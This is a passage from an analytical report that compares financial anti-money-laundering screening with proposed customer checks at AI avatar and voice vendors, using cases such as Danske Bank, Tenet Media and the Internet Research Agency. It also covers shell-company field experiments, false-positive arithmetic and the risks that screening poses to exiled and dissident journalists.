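Tenet's bank would have seen the senders' names and probably the notes. Each transfer also passed through an American bank in Manhattan that connected the foreign bank to Tenet's, but the Manhattan bank had no relationship with Tenet and no reason to know what business it was in. The indictment doesn't show whether either bank asked questions. They may have reported the transfers without the public knowing, because American banks have to keep such reports secret. The case therefore doesn't prove that monitoring failed.

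A search for a beneficial owner would probably have led to the founders, Lauren Chen and her husband, Liam Donovan. One founder wrote in a private message that "we own the channel" while the investors owned the rights to the content. A funder who supplies nearly all of a company's money can influence it without owning any shares.

The founders allegedly knew who was paying. Both had worked for RT, and prosecutors quote private messages in which they call the investors "the Russians". Chen rejects the allegations. She says the videos came solely from the creators' sincerely held beliefs, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged either founder, and according to the indictment, the scheme deceived two of the commentators.

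No judge or jury has tested the account of the money. In December 2025, The Bulwark's *Trump Admin Scores Visa for Founder of Russian Propaganda Outlet* reported that the case was still open and that the two Russian defendants remained at large. Chen and Donovan, Canadians who had left the United States after losing their right to work there, returned that month with help from a State Department official. In June 2026, Columbia Journalism Review described the case as open "but in paralysis".

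### Which step failed?

In the table below, "incentives" means the institution knew enough to act, or could have paid to find out, but had a reason not to. "Missing information" means it asked and received a false or misleading answer.

| Institution | Step that failed | What it knew | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danske Bank | Finding owners and monitoring, then acting on warnings | By February 2014, that some customers were highly suspicious | Incentives |
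| American banks serving Danske | Verifying another bank's answers | What Danske told them, and their own share of the payments | Missing information |
| TD Bank | Monitoring | That its programme had gaps | Incentives |
| Bank 1 and PayPal | Verifying identity | Real people's details and working account numbers | Missing information |
| Banks handling Tenet's transfers | Purpose and monitoring, if either failed | Senders and payment notes that didn't fit a video company | Unknown |

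The two influence operations seem to differ from the two bank scandals. There is no sign that Bank 1 or PayPal wanted the Internet Research Agency's business, which was worth very little to them. The applicant had given them true details that belonged to someone else. Staff who were more willing to turn away business wouldn't have solved that, but a better test might have, such as comparing the applicant's face with a genuine identity document.

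The Danske and TD cases suggest that banks' checks could have caught more of these customers if the banks had wanted to catch them. Auditors and a whistleblower found Danske's problem in Estonia, and TD knew about risks that it declined to spend money on. It is unclear whether catching more launderers would have stopped them or sent them to another bank.

The cases can't establish that incentives matter for laundering and information matters for propaganda. There are only two of each kind, and they came to light in different ways. Investigators also had much less reason to examine Bank 1's motives than Danske's, because they were treating Bank 1 as a victim.

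### What a vendor would inherit

TD's case is the closest parallel to a vendor's cheap plans. TD's executives wanted to avoid added expense and inconvenience for customers, and every extra check at sign-up brings both. A vendor with a $19 plan has even less to spend on each customer, but it also has less reason to protect a bad one, since it loses almost nothing by closing a $19 account. Vendors will probably neglect cheap accounts until a journalist asks about them.

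Enterprise contracts carry a risk more like Danske's. The customers Synthesia verifies before letting them make political videos are also the ones a sales team would most like to keep. There is no public evidence that an avatar or voice vendor has knowingly kept a propagandist for the revenue. A vendor could guard against this by giving the final decision about a customer to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the contract, and by making sure that moderators' warnings reach that person.

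The Internet Research Agency's accounts show the risk of relying on payment cards to screen customers. A vendor that counts on the issuing bank's checks is in much the same position as PayPal, which relied on some bank accounts held in the names of people who didn't know the accounts existed. ElevenLabs could block a card from a Russian bank, but it would have no similar reason to block a card that an American bank had issued to an operator using a stolen identity.

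If vendors began verifying identities properly, somebody would probably start selling verified accounts. Pinedo had a business because payment companies used a check that people wanted to get past. A vendor could make such accounts less useful by repeating the check at unpredictable times, but not if the seller stayed available to help, as Pinedo did with the trial deposits.

An agency that gives its clients logins stands between them and the vendor, as Danske stood between its customers and the American banks. The vendor could require the agency to confirm that it has checked its clients, but the agency has a financial reason to say yes. A false answer would give the vendor grounds to close the account later, but the requirement wouldn't keep the client out in the meantime unless the vendor sometimes checked the answer itself.

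Unlike a bank, an avatar or voice vendor can't see the money moving through a customer's account. The indictment doesn't mention avatars or cloned voices, but suppose Tenet had bought an enterprise plan from an avatar vendor. Tenet was a real American company with identifiable founders, a Nashville address and a bank account. If the vendor had asked its purpose, it could have truthfully said that it made political commentary, and its scripts would have matched. Columbia Journalism Review noted that the videos hardly differed from what many of the commentators were already saying. The vendor would not have seen the transfers from Istanbul or the note about iPhones.

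A vendor could ask political customers to name their main funders, but Tenet could have named Eduard Grigoriann. To catch him, an analyst would have had to contact the bank listed on his profile or ask for proof of where his money came from. That would take a few hours for each customer.

One commentator's contract paid $100,000 per weekly video, enough to cover Synthesia's $19-a-month plan for more than 400 years. RT was buying presenters who already had millions of followers, which no avatar vendor can supply.

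### What the records were good for afterwards

Bank records were still useful after the checks had failed. Prosecutors could list when the Internet Research Agency's staff opened accounts, the victims' initials and the last digits of the account numbers the staff bought. A PayPal spokesperson said at the time that the company was working with law enforcement (Fortune, 2018). Investigators also found Pinedo, who testified before a grand jury. If the agency could have paid without leaving records, much of this would have been very hard to reconstruct.

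The help came late in both cases. Prosecutors charged the agency fifteen months after the election. They acted faster against RT, publishing the indictment in September 2024, two months before the presidential election, but Tenet had already been publishing for ten months. YouTube then announced that it would remove Tenet's channel and four others associated with Chen. The exposure ended the operation, which the banks' checks had failed to do.

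Bank records alone wouldn't have connected Tenet to RT. They led to companies in Turkey, the Emirates and Mauritius, and the published evidence doesn't trace the money back any further. Investigators identified the two employees from login records. Someone calling herself Helena Shudra gave Tenet's staff instructions on Discord, a messaging service. In early 2024 her account connected about 173 times from a Moscow internet address that Afanasyeva also used for her personal Gmail. Investigators linked Kalashnikov to his Discord account in the same way.

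Avatar and voice vendors can also keep login records, which costs far less than verifying passports. A vendor couldn't have made this match alone, because Google held the Gmail records, but it could have kept its own login records for investigators to request. The method also depended on carelessness. Afanasyeva allegedly used the same connection for her cover identity and her private email, whereas the Russian operators OpenAI caught had connected through a VPN.

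## Does customer screening in finance reduce crime, and at what cost?

Court cases show how particular banks failed, but not how often screening fails or how many criminals it deters. Researchers can measure part of the failure rate by posing as suspicious customers and recording which firms ask for a passport. The effect on crime is much harder to measure. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that money laundering has become rarer, harder or more expensive, though they did find evidence that the system helps the police.

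### Shopping for an untraceable company

Criminals who want a shell company usually buy one from a corporate service provider, a firm that registers companies for other people. FATF's standard requires that authorities be able to find out who really owns any company. In practice, this depends on whether the provider asked for identity documents.

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a test of this using 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants who each wanted a company, mentioned taxes and confidentiality, and usually asked what documents the provider would need. The researchers assigned the emails to providers at random, so they could attribute consistent differences in the replies to the customer details in the emails.

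The neutral consultants came from rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden and New Zealand. Those meant to signal a corruption risk came from countries such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. One of them, "Abdullo Ogorodov", wanted privacy "in case of any complications down the road". Those meant to signal a risk of terrorist financing were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim aid organisations. Other versions of the email cited the international rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

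Of the providers that replied, 22% asked for no identity documents, and another 26% would accept uncertified ones. Slightly more than a quarter refused the business. About a quarter asked for a certified copy of a passport or similar document, which was the researchers' standard for full compliance. In the United States, only 10 of 1,722 providers met that standard.

The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach to get an offer of a company with no documents required. Worldwide, excluding most of the American providers, the count was 12, and emailing that many might take an afternoon. It was about 25 in tax havens but only about 8 in rich countries, which had pressed the tax havens to improve. Anonymity could also be cheap, since one provider told a customer with the terrorism profile that it could register the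 company anonymously for "an extra $25".

The warning signs most affected whether a provider replied at all. The table shows results from the international sample. Its last four columns are shares of the replies, calculated from the study's counts.

| Customer | Emails sent | Replied | Asked for certified documents | Accepted uncertified documents | Asked for no documents | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
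| Neutral | 1,118 | 55% | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 46% | 33% | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 42% | 37% | 26% | 13% | 24% |
| Offered extra money | 381 | 50% | 28% | 35% | 12% | 25% |

Findley and colleagues write that providers who answered the corruption profile were less likely to demand certified documents, but their counts barely support this, since the difference is between 33% and 34%. The drop was larger as a share of all emails sent, but most of it came from providers who didn't reply. It is safer to conclude that providers who replied treated a probable bribe-taker much like a Swedish consultant.

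Most providers that ignored enquiries were not doing so to avoid risky customers. When the researchers sent a harmless enquiry to firms that had never answered, more than 90% ignored that too. But the terrorism profile lowered the reply rate by 13 percentage points, so some providers may have screened customers by not replying.

### Asking banks for an account

For a later experiment, the same researchers registered real companies. They sent about 5,000 banks more than 15,000 emails asking to open accounts, as ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) and the researchers' own papers describe. One of the researchers owned the companies. The emails contained no false statements, but they didn't mention that they were part of a study.

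The main warning sign was the company's country of registration. Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Registration in the British Virgin Islands or the Seychelles was meant to suggest tax evasion, Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh corruption, and Pakistan terrorist financing. Some emails also stated that the owner would not reveal his identity. The researchers varied the stated value of the company's business from $500,000 to $30 million to test whether banks were greedy.

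According to an early draft of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), about 23% of the emails got a reply. The Pakistan connection and the demand for secrecy made banks more likely to refuse, but not more likely to ask who owned the company, which is what the rules tell them to do with a risky customer. Banks were less likely to ask for proper identification from the tax-haven companies than from the Australian and New Zealand ones. The amount of money on offer made no measurable difference.

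Findley, Nielson and Sharman softened their conclusion about risk over time. In the abstract accompanying *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, they call banks "moderately responsive to risk" but describe the effects as small. In the journal's summary of *Banking bad?* (2024), they suggest that banks may simply follow habits and standard procedures. The 116 scholars they surveyed for the draft expected banks to react far more strongly.

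Vendors would depend on risk rating to keep screening affordable, but in this experiment even banks, which have more information and much more practice, seldom varied their checks according to the customer.

In about a third of their requests for identity documents, banks and other firms did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's owner, so the person who sent the email could have supplied their own passport. A customer could pass such a check honestly without revealing the owner. Similarly, a researcher in Lima could have opened an account for the Social Research Center without knowing who ran it.

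Both experiments relied on email enquiries, and a bank whose reply seemed lax might have asked more questions before opening an account. The results are therefore strong evidence of how readily firms offer their services, but weaker evidence of how many bad customers eventually get them.

### Ten years of new rules

Many governments tightened their rules on company ownership after the first experiment. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared that experiment with a second round of about 5,400 emails sent in 2020 and 2021. Offers to provide a company without asking for any documents rose from 8.7% of all emails to 10%, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%.

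The researchers compiled a new list of providers for the second round, so the small changes may reflect different firms rather than worse behaviour. Still, the comparison makes a large improvement unlikely. Part of the reason may be that several governments had put their effort into public registers of owners without checking the entries. The British register, for example, listed "Heaven" as the country of residence of a Mr Jesus Christ.

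### How much criminal money do governments seize?

Critics of the system often compare the money governments confiscate from criminals with the money criminals make. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that organised crime makes hundreds of billions of dollars a year and says governments confiscate less than 1% of it (UNODC's *Economic and Financial Crime*).

Ronald Pol's estimate is even lower. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concluded that the policy has an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the figures behind this estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1%.

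Researchers have to build the $3 trillion total from estimates of drug sales, fraud and other crimes, because nobody records it directly. National figures on illicit money flows "still remain limited worldwide", according to UNODC's *Illicit financial flows related to cross-border drug trafficking*.

Recent totals also measure different things. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite a Nasdaq estimate that $3.1 trillion in illicit funds flowed through the financial system in 2023. They also cite a coalition against financial crime that put criminal proceeds at $3.6 trillion, of which criminals laundered $2.7 trillion. Banks had much less chance of noticing the other $0.9 trillion, because criminals never laundered it.

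The uncertainty affects the exact percentage more than the general conclusion. If criminals made only $1 trillion a year, the $3 billion intercepted would still be 0.3% of it. For $3 billion to be 5%, the total would have to be $60 billion, far below the UN's figure for organised crime alone. The amount intercepted could also be wrong, and Pol acknowledges that the data are "poorly validated" (quoted in *Anti-money laundering* on the finance website The Jolly Contrarian). But it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion much.

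One would also expect a small share partly because of the way many criminals live. Nazzari and Reuter point out that drug dealers receive cash, use it to buy more drugs and spend much of the rest on everyday expenses. Bank checks cannot intercept this money if it never enters a bank.

### The price of compliance

Nazzari and Reuter put the cost of the system "surely in the hundreds of billions of dollars globally", as quoted in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Pol estimates that it costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion a year. Both figures are rough, and Nazzari and Reuter consider the costs impossible to quantify properly, according to Sharman's *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime* (2025), which summarizes research presented that January.

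Some of the spending seems to achieve very little. Sharman describes a large survey by ACAMS, an association of compliance specialists, whose members wanted the authorities to specify what the rules were meant to achieve. The aim matters because catching launderers can require different work from protecting the financial system's reputation. Sharman also describes banks sending the authorities large numbers of poor-quality reports, apparently to protect themselves from criticism. A bank may pay for a procedure it knows is useless because a regulator will check that the procedure was followed.

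Pol calculates that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sum recovered from criminals. This comparison treats recovering money as the purpose of screening and leaves out any crime that screening prevents. By this measure, screening that prevented all crime would be a waste of money, because there would be nothing to recover.

### What seizures leave out

Defenders of screening can make a much better case than the seizure figures suggest. A drug trafficker who can't open an account in his own name has to buy a shell company, pay somebody to act as its director or move cash by road. Each of these costs money and involves another person who might talk. That will make some schemes not worth the trouble and deter some would-be criminals from starting. Totals of confiscated money don't measure the crimes prevented this way.

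The records also help prosecutors identify people, as they did with the Internet Research Agency. Governments could hardly enforce financial sanctions if banks didn't know their customers' names. A sanctioned official who has to hold money through a cousin and three companies still has the money, but he has less control over it and a greater risk that the cousin will betray him.

When Nazzari and Reuter presented their review in the Bahamas, FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, raised the further objection that the system was still developing. He said FATF's next round of country assessments would concentrate on whether the rules worked. According to Sharman, participants also pointed out that nobody can observe the same world without controls on money laundering. Laundering might have grown enormously if banks had never asked questions.

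That objection is fair, and Nazzari and Reuter accept that the poor data make any verdict tentative, either way. But it gives the defenders only limited support, because they have to show a benefit to justify costs of this size. If screening had made laundering much more expensive, some sign should have appeared after 35 years, for example in the fees launderers charge, but the review found no such evidence.

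There is better evidence that screening helps investigators. Nazzari and Reuter summarise American findings that reports from banks and casinos frequently support cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and others who launder large sums. The reports add details or corroborate what investigators already know. The findings don't show how many cases would have failed without the reports, but help to investigators is the one benefit that even the system's critics generally accept.

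Some evidence also suggests that launderers react to controls. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2025), in *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, studied tougher rules in offshore financial centres and found that illicit money could move into small front companies and property at home. The study doesn't show that launderers committed less crime as a result. None of these studies measures how much screening contributes to enforcing sanctions.

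### Customers who lose their banks

Regulators tell banks to judge risky customers individually, but they also fine banks for keeping a customer who turns out to be a criminal. A bank earns little from a small account and gets no reward for correctly trusting its owner. Refusing a whole category of risky customers, a practice known as de-risking, is cheaper than investigating each one. Sharman gives the example of banks that cut off remittance firms, which send migrants' earnings to their families.

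The bank experiment suggests how this happens. Banks were more likely to refuse a company if it was linked to Pakistan, but no more likely to investigate it. Refusing protects a bank as well as a careful check would, and costs much less. But it leaves an honest Pakistani company without an account, when a check would only have required it to answer some questions.

Poorer countries suffer most. The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that banks commonly cut ties with certain low-income countries, which makes financial services harder for everyone there to get. South Sudan has not managed to meet FATF's standards, has trouble securing international finance and has received less development aid. Its government may well deserve some of the distrust, but even a business in Juba with a clean record has trouble paying foreign suppliers.

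In Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, Reuter gives the example of a Somali refugee whose bank won't send money home because it can't rule out a link to terrorism. Jeff Rowes, a lawyer for money-transfer businesses near the Mexican border, says his clients are losing customers because federal law makes them identify people who send even modest sums. Neither account measures the scale of these effects, and Rowes is arguing for his clients.

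The article also describes a real customer, Alida, a retired woman in Maryland. Someone had used her identity to deposit a suspicious $10,000 cheque, and her bank closed the account. Because banks share warnings about customers, no other bank in the state would accept her. For a month she couldn't get her social security money and had to borrow from her daughters. It took 16 months and a volunteer lawyers' service to get the warnings removed, and her bank never explained its decision.

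There is less evidence on charities, but the shell-company experiment is suggestive. The fictitious consultants in the terrorism profile had done nothing wrong. They came from places such as Lebanon and Yemen, advised Muslim aid organisations and, like the neutral consultants, wanted confidentiality. They were answered less often, which the researchers treated as a partial success. A real charity adviser with the same profile would presumably have been answered less often too. Because the researchers changed nationality, residence and clients together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the charity work.

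Governments sometimes cause this harm deliberately. Sharman reports that papers at the conference raised concerns about the use of money-laundering laws against political opponents and civil society in both democracies and authoritarian states. A similar screening duty for avatar and voice vendors would probably be even easier to abuse, because it would single out customers who make political videos.

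De-risking should also worry vendors because they have less financial reason than banks to keep customers who seem risky. A vendor loses almost nothing by turning away a Somali news site on a cheap plan, while a bank that turns away a remittance firm loses regular business.

### Weak screening or weak enforcement?

Stronger enforcement could probably fix much of the failure found in the shell-company experiment. Findley and colleagues found that corporate service providers in several countries that regulate them almost always asked for identity documents. Providers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered the fictitious consultants a company without identity documents. Developing countries also did better than rich ones, so the cost of checking can't be the main obstacle.

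Other results support this finding, though less clearly. In the 2022 comparison, countries with stricter written rules generally had more compliant providers. The researchers call the relationship "relatively strong", but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance between countries. Among American providers, mentioning the tax authority reduced offers to set up a company without documents from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%, partly because fewer firms replied.

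Banks are regulated almost everywhere, but large fines don't seem to hurt them much. Nazzari and Reuter cite research finding that fines for breaking money-laundering rules, if anything, raise a bank's share price. Regulators may also reward the wrong behaviour. FATF's president complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took "a basic tick-box approach", which would help explain why banks in the experiment paid so little attention to risk.

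The seizure figures are poor evidence on either point, because confiscation depends on police, prosecutors and courts as well as banks. A country's banks could screen customers very well and its authorities could still seize almost nothing.

Some of the other problems would remain even with perfect enforcement. A bank can check every passport and still miss an owner who sends somebody else to apply. Criminals can also spend cash without using a bank, or move their money somewhere with weaker checks. Tougher enforcement would probably make de-risking worse, because larger fines for accepting criminals give banks a stronger reason to refuse honest customers who resemble them.

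## How many honest customers would be stopped for each operator caught?

Very few of an avatar or voice vendor's customers are likely to be working for a state, so even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag honest people. If the vendor has a very large customer base, a check that catches half of the operators and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers can stop thousands of honest people while catching only a handful of operators.

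### Ten operators and ten thousand others

Three numbers determine how often a flag is correct. Let p be the share of operators among all customers, s the share of operators that the check flags, and f the share of honest customers that it flags. The flagged operators then make up ps of all customers. Honest customers are 1 − p of the total, so the wrongly flagged ones, known as false positives, make up (1 − p)f. The share of flags that are correct is therefore:

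ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a hypothetical vendor has 1,000,000 customers, 20 of whom are operators. Its check flags half of the operators (s = 50%) and 1% of the honest customers (f = 1%). It therefore flags 10 operators and about 10,000 honest customers, so about one flag in a thousand is correct.

Catching more operators would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the check flagged all 20, only two flags in a thousand would be correct. Wrongly flagging fewer honest customers would help far more, but for half of the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about ten people in the million. A test of hidden political sponsorship seems very unlikely to be that accurate.

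A high accuracy figure can hide this problem, because a check that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99.998% of the invented vendor's customers. About 99.6% of identity decisions are accurate, according to *Plans & Pricing*, the sales page of Veriff, a company that makes such checks. If every error fell on an honest customer, the check would wrongly stop 4,000 people in a million. An operator's unsuspecting employee could also pass without counting as an error.

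### Checking only news and politics

The vendor could instead check only the customers who want to make news or political content. Suppose there are 20,000 such accounts and 16 of the 20 operators are among them. The same check would flag 8 operators and about 200 honest customers, so about one flag in 26 would be correct. This share is higher than before only because operators are 40 times as common in this smaller group.

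If an analyst's review of each flagged account costs $50, the broad check costs about $500,000, or $50,000 per operator caught. The restricted check costs $10,400, or $1,300 per operator. It misses two operators that the broad check would catch, which seems a small loss for sparing 9,800 honest customers.

But operators can learn which requests trigger the check. They might describe an election bulletin as staff training, or write about grain prices and leave the president out. The table shows the effect of operators leaving the restricted group while its honest members stay.

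| Who the vendor checks | Operators in the group | Operators flagged | Honest customers flagged | Correct flags | Review cost per operator caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 customers | 20 | 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% | About $50,000 |
| 20,000 news and political accounts | 16 | 8 | About 200 | 3.8% | $1,300 |
| The same accounts, after half the operators leave | 8 | 4 | About 200 | 2% | About $2,600 |
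| The same accounts, after most operators leave | 2 | 1 | About 200 | 0.5% | About $10,000 |

In the last row, the vendor catches only one of its 20 operators but still spends about $10,000 on reviews, because nearly all the reviews are of honest customers. Even so, the restricted check costs less per operator caught than the broad one.

If the vendor decides what is political by reading scripts, rather than relying on what customers say they are making, operators have to tone down their material to avoid the check. Some propaganda can be toned down and still work, but a video telling people how to vote probably can't.

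The example assumes that the analyst recognises every operator the check flags, which makes screening look more effective than it would be. An hour's review would have exposed the International Burke Institute but probably not the Social Research Center. If analysts recognised half of the flagged operators, each catch would take twice as many reviews. Analysts would also turn away some honest customers. If they wrongly rejected 5% of the 10,000 in the broad check, 500 honest customers would lose their accounts, along with at most 10 operators.

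### Real customers and real prices

HeyGen had more than 30 million users by June 2026, according to its chief executive's announcement, *HeyGen Doubles to $200M ARR in Eight Months* (Xu, 2026). A check that wrongly flagged 1% of them would stop 300,000 people. Reviewing those 300,000 people at $50 each would cost $15 million, or 7.5% of the company's annual recurring revenue. Many of HeyGen's users probably made one free video and never came back, so the number of active customers may be much smaller.

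Synthesia's count is smaller because it counts customers, and one customer can be a company with thousands of employees. Sacra, an investment research company, put the number at over 60,000 in 2025. Synthesia is publicly known to have shut down four accounts over suspected influence campaigns in 2022 and 2023. If 60,000 customers included four operators, the same check would flag two of them and about 600 honest customers, costing about $15,000 per operator caught. The true number of operators could be much higher, because the four are only those that outsiders noticed.

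Checking a passport costs little compared with an analyst's time. Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* lists prices of $1.50 to compare an identity document with a selfie and 50 cents to look up an American social security number. Persona, which runs Anthropic's identity checks, charges $250 a month for 500 checks and $1.50 for each additional one, according to Trust Swiftly (2026), a competitor that compared published prices.

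These small fees add up because every customer in the group has to pass the check, including the ones nobody flags. Checking the invented vendor's million customers at $1.50 each would add $1.5 million and raise the cost per operator caught from $50,000 to about $200,000. In the restricted group, the cost would rise from $1,300 to about $5,000. Large vendors could probably negotiate a discount.

A $50 review is also far shallower than a bank's. Banks spend an average of $2,598 reviewing a corporate client, according to a Fenergo survey reported in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Research* (2023). Fenergo sells software for these reviews and so has a commercial interest in a high figure, but even a tenth of that sum would be about five times the cost assumed here. At $2,598 per review, the restricted check would cost about $68,000 per operator caught and the broad one about $2.6 million.

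Broad screening would put 10,000 honest people under suspicion to find 10 operators, some of whom were making videos that hardly anyone watched. That is a stronger argument against it than cost. Spread over a million customers, the $1.50 identity check and the reviews come to about $2 per customer, which a vendor charging $19 a month could afford, though a vendor with millions of free users would find it harder.

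### Errors that the formula leaves out

No avatar or voice vendor has published how many honest customers it wrongly flags as operators. The closest figures come from Anthropic, a chatbot maker, and combine bans for every kind of violation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals between January and June 2026.

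About 11% of the appeals therefore succeeded, roughly half the rate that Synthesia reported for rejected content in 2024. The 42,000 successful appeals are 0.4% of all bans, but that isn't the error rate, because more than 96% of the bans drew no appeal. Many of those account holders presumably knew they had broken the rules, while others may have given up or opened an account with a competitor. The f in the formula is a share of all honest customers, so calculating it would also require the number of honest accounts, which these figures don't include.

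Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months, about an eighth of the later total. The totals can't show whether abuse grew, enforcement became stricter, or both. If an avatar vendor's bans rose as quickly, the vendor would need many more people to handle appeals, or honest customers would wait longer for an answer.

Other honest customers leave before anyone flags them. WealthBriefingAsia's *More Financial Institutions Suffer Onboarding Abandonment* reports a 2025 Fenergo survey of 600 decision-makers in finance, in which 70% said their firms had lost clients in the past year because sign-up was slow. On average, 10% of applicants gave up. A selfie and a passport scan take minutes, so a vendor should lose a smaller share than a bank. But if 10% of the 20,000 news and political customers gave up, the vendor would lose 2,000 customers, ten times as many as the check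 wrongly flagged.

Some of the honest customers stopped would be small newsrooms. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, experimented with AI videos, mainly using HeyGen and ElevenLabs. According to its *Como hacer videos con IA* (2026), the first video took longer to make than planned, and later ones still took a lot of the team's time. A newsroom already unsure whether the tool is worth the effort could easily abandon it if a review took two weeks.

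### Who gets flagged

A false-positive rate of 1% is an average, and honest customers don't share the risk equally. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 news and political accounts belong to exiles and dissidents, and the check flags 30% of them because they hide their location or have unusual papers. Those 60 people would be almost a third of the honest customers flagged, though their group holds only 1% of the accounts.

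Honest journalists and dissidents can look suspicious for good reasons. A journalist in exile may live in one country with an expired passport from another, whose consulate won't renew it. A journalist who stayed at home may use a VPN to get around censorship, which produces the same mismatch between location and profile that FATF lists as a warning sign. Country blocks are even less selective. ElevenLabs' block on Belarus excludes both independent reporters in Minsk and government ministries. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, and a dissident can do that as easily as an operator.

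If the invented vendor refused the whole group, as some banks have done with customers they consider risky, it would lose only 200 accounts out of a million.

### Newsreaders nobody could arrest

After Venezuela's disputed presidential election on 28 July 2024, Nicolás Maduro's government began arresting people who questioned the result. By the time Stefano Pozzebon reported on the crackdown for CNN in *In Venezuela, AI news anchors aren’t replacing journalists. They’re protecting them*, the authorities had detained at least 16 journalists and were still holding all but four. They had also suspended some journalists' passports. Marianela Balbi, who directs a press organisation in Caracas, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that those arrested while covering protests could face 30 years in prison and had no access to private lawyers (CPJ (2024)).

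On 13 August, independent outlets launched Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet"), a news programme with two AI presenters called La Chama and El Pana. Outlets such as Efecto Cocuyo had already stopped printing bylines (Latin America Reports' *Operation Retweet*). Real journalists wrote the scripts, and Connectas, a Colombia-based journalism organisation, coordinated the work. Its director, Carlos Huertas, wanted the avatars to be the "face" of the news because reporters in the field were in much more danger (Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024)).

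About 20 Venezuelan news sites posted the four-minute programme on their social media accounts, according to Rueda (2024), in *Venezuelan journalists use AI to avoid government scrutiny*. The journalists also designed the clips for forwarding on WhatsApp, where they would be harder for the government to trace. Bragança (2025), in *Uso de inteligência artificial na cobertura jornalística política em ambientes autoritários*, reports the project's estimate that its reach grew from 6 million to 41 million people in two months. Estimated reach is a loose measure, and nobody outside the project seems to have checked these figures.

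A year before Operación Retuit, pro-government campaigns had used AI newsreaders to spread false stories, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024). A vendor's analyst might have had trouble telling Operación Retuit from those campaigns, because it was a new political programme with invented presenters and anonymous writers, a foreign organisation coordinated it, and many accounts posted the same videos. The team soon added an English version and wanted Russian and Chinese ones too.

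The scripts wouldn't have shown whether the customer was honest or an operator. Bragança analysed 15 episodes and found them openly critical of the government, emotional and often ironic, so a moderator looking for polarising material would have found plenty.

On screen, La Chama and El Pana told viewers that they were not real, whereas the pro-government videos had passed off the avatar Noah as an American newsreader. An operator could copy that disclaimer, but a more reliable difference was that Connectas publicly took responsibility for the programme, and an analyst could have telephoned Huertas. The programme later won a Spanish journalism prize, which Casa Real, the Spanish royal household, describes as honouring the work of 14 outlets. The prize would have reassured an analyst, but it came too late for a decision in August 2024.

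Rueda, Reuters and Pozzebon don't name the avatar software, so it isn't clear what checks the journalists had to pass. Connectas could probably have passed a company check, since it operated outside Venezuela and its director gave interviews under his own name. A Caracas newsroom without a foreign partner would have had to submit an editor's own identity documents.

Connectas would have had trouble when the vendor asked whom the videos were for, because an honest answer could have put people in prison. "Roberto", an editor who took part, would not let CNN publish his real name, and he would have had good reason to keep it out of a vendor's files. A vendor could accept the names of the outlets without the names of their staff, but a front organisation would accept the same terms.

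Shelly Palmer, a professor of advanced media at Syracuse University, told CNN that people who used the avatars without expert knowledge of covering their digital tracks were "100% exposed". If Palmer is right, vendors' login and payment records already endanger these customers. A passport check could still add a lot to the risk, because a passport scan gives an investigator a name and a photograph, while a login record gives an internet address that still has to be traced.

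The danger continued after Maduro's capture. The authorities detained at least 14 journalists covering the legislature's opening session, but released most of them, according to the Reuters Institute's *These are the exiled Venezuelan journalists joining forces*. A vendor that keeps identity records for five years, as banks do, can't know who will be in power when somebody steals them.

### Keeping copies of passports

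In October 2025, for example, the messaging service Discord announced that an intruder had accessed customer support data and may have seen photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Discord said in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the intruder wanted a ransom. The hackers claimed that the breach was larger, which Discord denied (The Record).

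A contractor had been using the photographs to review appeals about users' ages, so the people exposed had sent in their documents to contest a decision. A wrongly flagged avatar customer would have to do much the same.

Supporters of screening can reply that a vendor could check only customers who want a risky feature, such as political video. It would then hold identity documents for 20,000 customers instead of a million, and the other 980,000 would have no documents on file to be exposed. But the smaller file would list people who make political videos, with their photographs and addresses, and a hostile government would find it much more useful than a general customer database.

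The vendor could also leave the documents with a specialist company and receive only a pass or a fail. Stripe, for example, lets its business customers delete users' data automatically. A specialist probably protects documents better than a start-up would, but outsourcing doesn't remove the risk. Discord blamed its breach on an outside contractor, 5CA, which replied that none of its systems were involved (Cyber Daily). Whichever company was right, the users lost control of their documents. Discord later tried an identity check by Persona on a small number of users, whose information could be stored for up to seven days (Fortune (2026)).

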